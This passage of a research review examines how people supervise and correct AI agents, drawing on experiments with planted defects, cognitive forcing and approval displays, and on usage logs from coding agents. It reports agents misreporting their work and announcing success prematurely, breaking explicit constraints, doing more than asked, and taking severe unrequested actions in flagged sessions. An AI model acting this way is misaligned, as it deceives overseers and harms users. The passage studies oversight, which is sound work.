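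Editing also did harm that did not come from crowding out. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who could edit it got a correct result less often (75% and 82%) than people who could not (95% and 89%). On average, the ability to edit slightly lowered plan quality. Editing took more mental effort and reduced people's confidence in the plan.

The edit records are harder to interpret. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Deleting a step takes one click, while adding one means writing it, so these counts fit the idea that people favour easy controls. But some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, which would be a good reason to delete steps.

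While the agent was working, people overrode its action 445 times by choosing another from a list and filling in the details, and wrote feedback only 254 times. Filling in a form is probably more work than typing a sentence, but it leaves nothing for the agent to misinterpret. The more frequent use of overrides matches the preference for control in the AMBIPOM study, and suggests that people don't simply pick whichever method takes the least typing.

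### Errors people saw and left alone

The Magentic-UI study gives a few examples of people noticing an error and not correcting it. Participants supervised three tasks at once, which is closer to how people might use agents at work. One asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, realised the agent had returned five of the six, and said five was "probably good enough". Another saw the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

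With an easier control, the first person might have asked for the missing recipe. It seems less likely to have helped the second, who had a serious reason to doubt the result and chose not to pursue it. Mozannar and colleagues didn't count either kind of case, so their study doesn't show how common each is.

Their interviews also show that not every edit is a repair. Seven of the 12 participants edited a plan before the agent started, usually to add a personal preference. People using Cocoa edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans, but they were working on open questions from their own research, which often had no right answer. People may edit a plan often because they are still deciding what they want.

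Cocoa did change how people spent their time. In a within-subjects experiment, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface with the same agent, spending about 25 minutes on each. They spent 15.2% of the Cocoa session working on the agent's outputs, compared with 3.1% of the chat session, and 33.6% inspecting outputs, compared with 54.1%. That is roughly three more minutes working on outputs and five fewer inspecting them.

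Participants may have spent less time reading because editing crowded it out, or because the layout was quicker to read. Some of their editing time also went to steps they had assigned to themselves. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than chat, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, but rated the results equally useful. The study had no planted errors and no independent grading of the work, so Feng and colleagues couldn't tell whether spending less time reading led participants to miss anything.

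### Better results or less effort?

In most comparisons with an ordinary interface, easier controls saved users effort or made them feel more in control, but the result changed little.

| Study | What became easier or felt better | Result with the ordinary interface | Result with the new interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabouri and colleagues | Less typing; more control | 50% of requirements met | 53% |
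| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Easier to intervene; more control | 13 premature announcements of success | 10 with Phasewise, 8 with Stepwise |
| He, Kim and colleagues | Less reported mental effort | 71% of answers correct | 63% |
| Feng and colleagues | Easier to steer | Usefulness rated 3.5 out of 5 | 3.5 |

These studies were too small to rule out a useful improvement. In the PISTA experiment, for example, success rates varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 23 percentage points worse to 29 points better. This rough 95% interval treats the sessions with each agent as independent, although the same people used both agents. Even a tool that fixed one more requirement per task could have gone undetected.

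Mozannar and colleagues found a much larger improvement when they changed what the user knew. They had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires browsing the web and reading files. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly by itself, and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan and could give hints. But this user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, when the agent failed to give one, so part of the gain came from answering for the agent rather than correcting it.

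Together with the hints in the data-analysis experiment, this suggests that people's main difficulty is knowing what to correct. A shorter message is still convenient for someone who already knows, and it could save them a lot of time over many tasks.

These experiments support the claim that controls change the mix of errors fixed, mainly because some controls can't repair some errors. They provide much less evidence of crowding out, where people miss more deep errors because they are busy correcting shallow ones. None measured this effect, and the comments about editable assumptions suggest the opposite. The clearest harm came from people changing plans that were already correct.

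## Experiments with obvious and hidden defects

If people check only the surface of an agent's work, they can be expected to fix obvious errors and miss hidden ones, even when both are easy to repair. *Looks Fine to Me*, a study from October 2026, tested this with a programming agent. Participants could repair a defect by messaging the agent or editing the code themselves. They left 61% of the hidden defects in place, even though these needed only small changes.

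### Six programming tasks

The 36 participants all knew some Python, and most described their skill as intermediate. Each had an agent write six short functions, such as one that works out what every member owes after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Before submitting a function, they had to run automatic checks on it and get a pass, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

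Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a blatant defect, such as returning an empty list, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment about the problem. The other two had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A function that merges overlapping classes in a timetable used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes.

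These silent defects were local, like the wrong exchange rate in the expense report. None were in the goal or the plan, so the experiment can't show how people handle structural errors.

The researchers measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight was how thoroughly participants thought they had checked and how confident they were in the result, each on a scale from one to five. Behavioural oversight was the checking they did, as recorded in logs, messages and video. Effective oversight was whether they had fixed the planted defect by the end. Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing.

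Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The blatant defects have no comparable rate, because participants couldn't hand over a function until it passed the checks. The researchers write that people readily identified these failures, but people also couldn't ignore them. A fair comparison would have to let participants hand over code that fails a check.

### Where the checking went wrong

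The researchers traced how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
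| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of the failures weren't due to a lack of checking. Often the check couldn't have exposed the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the missing refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal them, because the balance should then be zero.

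Only 4 of the 43 failures came after the person had recognised the defect. Even if the effort of correcting the agent caused all four, eliminating that effort would have raised the share of defects fixed only from 39% to 45%. People fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised through their own targeted tests. At that rate, they would have fixed about 87% of all defects if they had recognised every one.

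Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

But people spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes compared with 6.1), and only one of 12 fixed the timetable defect, while nine of 12 fixed the billing defect. Knowing what to test probably mattered more than time. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

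Eye movements didn't reliably show who would fix a defect. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes paused on fewer spots per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other paused on more spots per minute when they succeeded. These measures describe eye movement in general, not whether people looked at the faulty line. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

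### Confidence and warnings

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for defects they missed. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People therefore had some sense of how hard they had looked, but they couldn't tell from that whether they had tested the right thing. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks, because someone who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more careful than someone who gave low ones.

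After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions. They fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The controls were the same in both rounds, so people fixed more defects mainly because they noticed more, though practice may also have helped.

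A blatant failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. This is weak evidence, since only six people were in the second group. Silent defects that came before a blatant one were also fixed about as often overall as those that came after. If the effect is real, it would fade quickly in ordinary work, where most of what a good agent produces is correct.

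People might also take an obvious mistake as a stronger warning than an excusable one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* with 577 people who could use an AI to make diagrams. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured how much people used the AI, not how carefully they checked its work.

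### Faster checking without more errors found

A better display could help people who don't know where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, tested several displays for Magentic-UI, the web agent. In one of its studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. They used three kinds of summary:

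- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a written summary with links to screenshots as evidence
- a specification, which listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

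The specification seemed to work best but took about a third longer. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The times also include thinking aloud and answering questions. On average, participants liked the specification best, but those who ranked the displays for checking put the agent's full log first.

The researchers then added a specification, highlights and links to the full log, and compared this new display with the plain log. Twelve new participants judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each display. They took 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the plain log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the plain log.

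The reported averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so that small gain came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the plain log. People who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident in it, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong. This may explain some of the false confidence. Participants also tended to check things that were clearly right or wrong. For example, nine of the 12 checked calculations, but participants often missed errors elsewhere in the process. They seem to have focused on the more obvious defects, although the researchers don't report whether this happened more often with the new display.

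*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, but explanations and sources could also make them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

### Friction added on purpose

Another approach is to make accepting an answer harder with a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to work through a checklist or rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI-assisted decisions in *To Trust or to Think*.

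The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked an ingredient in the picture, so the error was fairly visible to anyone who looked. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

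| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Forcing barely changed overall results. The averages imply that it made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, with roughly 67% correct instead of 72%.

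People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Across the designs, people who preferred an interface tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a company that chooses a design by asking users which they like could let more errors through. Forcing seemed to help people who enjoy difficult thinking more than those who don't, at least when the researchers counted both the ingredient and its replacement.

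*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on plans written by a language model. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The draft followed the plan, so it contained the same error. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, some did both, and the rest just clicked to continue.

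Participants who were asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who were asked "what if" missed the most. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants rated the two questions together as most helpful, although the combination didn't produce the best results. The questions didn't significantly change the overall mental load of the tasks.

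A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order for accuracy, with the assumptions group last. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two rankings as consistent. The second analysis also reversed the difference between plans with and without errors, perhaps because the model was accidentally predicting wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, asking about assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with asking nothing, but if the model is correct as reported, it more than halved the odds of a correct answer. Until someone resolves this, the study is poor evidence either way.

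The questions about assumptions were also limited to steps already in the plan, so none pointed directly to a missing step. A finance assistant could examine the assumptions behind the three subsidiaries listed in the expense report without remembering that a fourth was missing.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One hid its answer unless the user held down four keys, and another required prompts of at least 20 words. All six increased workload, the time people took and their sense that the writing was their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. Chen and Gero concluded that friction could help when it kept people engaged with the writing, but hindered them when their effort went into managing the interface. They didn't test whether people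 caught more errors.

Forcing may also backfire by making people more inclined to accept a machine's output. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites an experiment on language-model hallucinations (invented claims) as evidence of this.

### Unseen errors and skipped checks

A hidden error can remain because the person never saw a sign of it, or because they saw a sign and decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. The experiment with silent defects mostly supports the first explanation. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in another five they had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. They were also highly confident in the result, and would probably have been less sure if they had ignored a warning.

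In the first study with Magentic-UI, three of the 12 participants raised concerns about the agent's process but decided not to verify it. One was the person who trusted aquarium prices from an unofficial website. In six attempts at the same task, the agent guessed the child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. These cases don't show whether effort was the reason people didn't verify the process or find the right price.

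People may also decide how hard to look before they see any sign of an error. One participant in the programming experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and didn't seem to deserve as much effort. The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. The effort of checking is part of why these people leave errors uncorrected, even though they never see them.

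The data suggest that people missed errors more often than they saw and ignored them, but can't show how many errors they missed because they had chosen not to look. Making errors easier to see wouldn't get all of them fixed, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was in plain view.

### Varying visibility and effort together

None of these experiments varied both how visible an error was and how much effort it took to correct. The billing task could be adapted to do this. Every participant would get the same refund error, but only half would see the total refunds next to the amount the program had subtracted. Within each half, some people could fix the faulty line by pressing one key, and the rest would have to describe the fault and wait several minutes for the agent to rewrite the function.

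Using the same error throughout would avoid a weakness of the original experiment, in which the blatant and silent defects were different mistakes. Participants would also need to be allowed to submit faulty code, with a bonus for correct work and some penalty for taking longer. Otherwise they would have little reason to leave an error unfixed after noticing it.

The researchers could also vary the effort needed to check, to find out whether people saw a sign of an error but didn't follow it up. Some participants might be able to open the individual refunds with one click, while others would have to find them in a long separate file. The researchers could use eye tracking to see whether people looked at the mismatched totals, and logs to see whether they then opened the refunds. If both groups looked at the totals equally often but the second group opened the refunds less often, the effort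 of checking would explain the difference.

To test for crowding out, researchers would need to add shallow errors to the same task, such as misspelled column names, and give some people a one-key control that fixes only those. They could then check whether these people notice fewer refund errors than people without the control. If people normally notice 40% of the hidden errors, detecting a drop to 30% would take about 350 independent observations in each group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The programming experiment had 71 silent-defect tasks in total.

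## Logs of people working with deployed coding agents

In most of the experiments, researchers knew which errors the agent had made because they had planted or found them beforehand. Usage logs cover far more work, done by people who needed the result, but nobody knows how many errors that work contained. The best logs come from programming agents. They show fairly clearly which controls people use, but much less clearly which errors go uncaught.

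### From approving every action to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

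Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they check each action before it runs, while experienced users let it work and step in when something looks wrong. Pausing the agent occasionally to send it a message takes fewer decisions than checking every action, but it works only if the user is watching.

This change can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions, though. For it to do so, people would have to interrupt about 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions without it, a gap that seems too large. (If all sessions have the same number of turns, those rates give 5% overall when 20% of sessions run without manual approval, and 9% when 40% do.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

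The users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from newer users from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may just reflect people finding the setting.

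Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't made an error. Anthropic used a model to group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32% of the total, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements.

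People also seem to be less involved in complicated work. Anthropic examined single actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes misclassified them as involving a person. Structural errors are probably more common in complex tasks. If so, people are less involved in the work where those errors are more common.

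### Rejected plans and approved commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026. By August, users accepted 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more often than commands. There are several other possible explanations, but if Anthropic is right, people may be saving their attention for structural errors.

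Plans are much rarer than commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from open-source programmers, mostly users of Claude Code. The September 2026 version contains about 916,000 shell commands (instructions to the operating system) and 2,966 finished plans, or 309 commands for every plan. Many commands run without needing approval. If one in three did need it, people who refused at Anthropic's rates would refuse about three commands for each plan they saw, and would reject 39% of the plans. They would therefore refuse about eight commands for every plan they rejected, even though they approve nearly every command.

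People in these logs also seem to stop the agent often when it presents a plan. Presenting a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. Based on the totals Baumann and colleagues report, people interrupted between a third and a half of all plans, depending on how many of the interrupted turns came from Claude Code. This is close to Anthropic's 39%, and some of these interruptions may be rejections that were recorded as interruptions.

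Rejecting a plan can be a way of improving it. If people start 100 tasks and eventually accept a plan for each, but send back 64 earlier versions, they have rejected 64 of 164 plans (39%) without necessarily finding a serious error in any of them. They may have wanted a different approach, or remembered a preference they hadn't mentioned. This fits with how people divided decisions with the agent in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

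Plans may also need changing far more often than commands. Suppose 35 of every 1,000 commands are bad and people refuse 30 of those, while 600 of every 1,000 plans need changing and people reject 390 of those. People would then be better at judging commands, catching 86% of the bad ones compared with 65% of the plans that need changing, even though they reject plans 13 times as often.

The experiment with 1,053 testers and a planted dangerous command gives at least one measure of what people miss in commands. A similar experiment could plant faults in Claude Code's plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* did test people with flawed plans, and most participants trusted them, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence of careful reading.

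It is also unclear why approvals rose from 93% to 97%. The agent may have improved, or the two figures may cover different users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may also approve because they need to get on with their work.

Many people let agents run a large share of commands without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as one that allows every Python program. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

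The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that allow-rules didn't remove. These rules should mostly remove routine prompts that people would have approved anyway, so the approval rate should have fallen as the rules spread, but it rose. Either the remaining prompts were also mostly harmless, or people had stopped reading those too.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Approval rates are less informative than what happened after people approved. Anthropic looked at this in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

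In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something rated 7 or higher for severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged each kind. If the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual-approval sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, about six of the flagged manual sessions and about seven of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm. The advantage of automatic mode would disappear if the system flagged automatic sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and it would be larger than it looks if the system flagged them less often than manual ones.

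The users also chose the mode themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anyone who follows that advice will use manual approval more for dangerous work, so more serious harm could occur in that mode even if they review the work well.

Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run without anyone being asked to approve them. An allow-rule for Python lets the agent run any Python program without asking, while automatic mode sets such broad rules aside. The 6.3% could therefore include harm from actions that people approved too quickly and from actions whose prompts they had switched off months earlier. The comparison gives some support to Anthropic's case for automatic mode, but it doesn't measure how well people judge the prompts they see.

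### How often people push back

Prompts and interruptions account for only part of people's corrections. Most corrections in the SWE-chat logs came as ordinary messages after the agent had finished a turn. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in 4.5%. The logs cover almost 18,000 sessions by 589 programmers who had installed a tool that records their conversations with agents and links them to the resulting code.

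Baumann and colleagues had a language model read each message, along with the conversation before it, and put it into one of four categories:

- a correction, which redirects the agent or supplies something it had missed
- a rejection, which refuses or reverses the work without saying what should replace it
- a failure report, such as a message that the program still crashes
- no pushback

The 45.7% combines the first three and includes some messages that don't correct an error. For example, "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as a correction under the labeling rules, even if the agent had done exactly what the user asked. "Change the button color to blue" doesn't count, because it reads as a normal next step, though a user might write either message after seeing the result and wanting something else.

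The model's labels aren't very accurate either. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, it correctly identified whether there was any pushback 79% of the time. The true rate of pushback could be anywhere from about 25%, if all the mistakes were false alarms, to 67%, if they were all misses. The model chose the right category out of four only 67% of the time, so the data are a poor basis for dividing pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports.

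Pushback was most common in building user interfaces and in debugging the records that version-control software keeps, at 74% of messages in each. Many interface errors show on the screen, so the high rate there fits the idea that people correct what they can see. But people also have strong tastes about how a page should look, and agents may make more mistakes in interface work. Debugging version-control records is hardly visual, and most of those messages came from a single project, the one that makes the recording tool.

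### Which errors people raise

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what programmers objected to. They studied 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from an earlier version of SWE-chat and 14,789 from another recording tool. They counted an episode of misalignment only if the programmer's later messages showed that something had gone wrong. A language model found 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half because the conversation didn't support them. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of those 200 to be genuine.

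Estimates of how often people correct agents depend heavily on how correction is defined. In command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues, using the stricter method, found about five episodes per 100 turns, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 46. The stricter method can count several complaints about the same error as one episode and should exclude changes of mind, but those differences probably don't explain all of the ninefold gap.

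The table shows what went wrong in these episodes. An episode can have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
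| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the user asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code, malformed commands and false reports together appeared in at most 43% of episodes. In at least 56%, users objected only to other problems, such as a broken constraint or a misread request. One or both of these two problems appeared in 38% to 65% of episodes, depending on how much their labels overlap. There was no separate category for design flaws.

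The labels describe what the agent did wrong, not how hard the error was to notice, so they don't show that people mostly correct deep errors. An error of intent can be easy to see. In one episode, a user asked for pagination and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The user noticed immediately because there was no way to go to the next page. In other episodes, agents kept asking for confirmation after users had told them not to. These errors are visible on the screen and may take one sentence to correct. By contrast, the wrong accounting basis in the expense report would break a constraint that the finance assistant might never think to check.

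The logs also omit many small errors. Tang and colleagues note that programmers may fix minor faults in the code editor without mentioning them, but are more likely to complain in writing when the agent breaks a constraint. Faulty code could therefore make up a larger share of the errors people fix than of the errors they write messages about.

The interface may affect which errors programmers complain about. Faulty code made up a larger share of complaints in editors, where the code is usually in view, than on the command line, even though programmers in an editor can fix the code without saying anything. The pattern held when Tang and colleagues compared only sessions from the same recording tool: faulty code came up in 23% of episodes in editors and 12% on the command line. But the two groups also used different agents for different kinds of work, so the display may not explain the difference.

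Users of editors could also have another reason not to message the agent. When the agent had done more than they asked, programmers took over and finished or reversed the work themselves in 13% of the episodes with a known resolution, compared with 6% across all types of error. Tang and colleagues think this is because clicking an undo button is easier than describing what to roll back. If they are right, the effort of correction affected how programmers dealt with these errors, but the explanation is a guess, and the 13% probably represents only about 20 cases.

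The logs rarely show whether a correction worked. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back. Agents may fix their own errors more often than this suggests, because an error that an agent found and repaired before anyone complained would not count as an episode. Episodes without a visible resolution may also have ended in a fix, since people tend to report that something is still broken but move on without comment when it works.

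In 90.5% of episodes, the only damage was to the user's time and trust. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. This is reassuring about the errors users raised during the session, but the figures would not include errors that surfaced weeks later.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of complaints about faulty code fell, while the share about false reports of success rose. Agents may have improved at coding faster than at describing their work, or people may have started reading less of the code, and a log of complaints would look much the same in either case.

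### Errors that leave no correction

Suppose the finance assistant tells the agent to fix the date format, then sends off a report with the wrong accounting basis. The log contains one error and one successful correction, just as it would if the accounting basis had been right. Counting corrections more carefully can't solve this problem, and anyone who trains an agent on the logs faces the same problem.

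Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users don't point out failures, using 100,000 ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. A newer and more capable model judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. But most of the conversations consisted of a single question and answer, so users often sent no later message that could have included a complaint. In longer conversations, users gave no overt sign of a problem in 50% of failures.

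People who said nothing may still have noticed the error. Many of them left abruptly, perhaps because they saw that the answer was useless. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve no agents, so the exact percentages don't apply to coding agents. Programmers working with an agent usually have to use the result, so they have more reason to complain.

People can also object without writing anything. Before saving work to the project, people in the SWE-chat data deleted about 30% of the lines that agents had written. Some deletions were presumably corrections, but others may have removed experiments that were no longer needed.

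The recording tool publishes the conversation along with the saved code, so a session may never enter the dataset if the user abandons all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues used a model to rate the success of the recorded sessions, which averaged 73 out of 100. They calculate that the average would fall to 59 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a zero.

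Beginners seem especially likely to give up. In Anthropic's study of expertise, people whom a model rated as novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. An easier way to express corrections might help those who can see that something is wrong but don't know how to explain it. The study is weaker evidence on whether experts correct agents more, because the model rated expertise partly on such corrections.

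Researchers can find some missed errors by inspecting the finished code. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on the project before and after each change. They compared the results across sessions according to how much of the saved code the agent had written.

| Who wrote the saved code | New security findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
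| The person | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.15 |
| The agent (over 99%) | 0.47 |

Users of Claude Code pushed back at about the same rate in all three cases, roughly 46%. People who left the coding to the agent objected as often as the others, but new security weaknesses were three to four times as common in the code they saved. This fits with people correcting the errors they can see and missing those that take a special search to find.

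This doesn't show that one kind of correction displaced the other. People may give agents different kinds of projects from those they code themselves, and a third of the findings came from one rule about the scripts that build and test software. Semgrep also finds only known patterns, so it would miss a misunderstood requirement.

### What later fixes and reversals could add

Some errors surface after the session, when a program crashes or a colleague reads the code. Anthropic included such cases when it tested its automatic reviewer on 52 dangerous actions from real work. Employees had refused some of these actions, and somebody had flagged the others afterwards. The later flags are valuable because a collection of only refusals would leave out the actions people missed at the time.

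Researchers can look for later repairs to code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed agents' changes after projects had accepted them. Within 30 days, 22.9% of these changes had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's changes in the same projects. Half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week, so even a short follow-up would add a good deal to the session logs.

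Other studies suggest the opposite. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that programmers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's changes and 1.6% of people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that apparently introduced them, and found that agents were responsible slightly less often than people. Earlier work described in *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more corrective maintenance.

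*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure what later happens to code. Searching the descriptions of later changes for words like "fix" and "bug" will give a different count from checking what each change repaired. A low rate of reversal could mean that the code was good, or that nobody had looked at it closely enough to find the problem.

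*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code, so code records miss another kind of error. For example, if someone approves a command that sends a private file to the wrong place, no later bug fix will reveal the mistake.

These studies mostly compare agents with people. To learn about correction channels, researchers would have to link each later fix to the session that produced the error, and record which controls the person had and what they corrected during that session. SWE-chat already links conversations to code, so part of this is feasible. Suppose a company gave a one-key control to a random half of its programmers. If crowding out occurred, that half would correct fewer deep errors during sessions and repair more afterwards. An increase in later repairs alone wouldn't establish crowding out, because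 those programmers might also have written hastier instructions and caused more errors.

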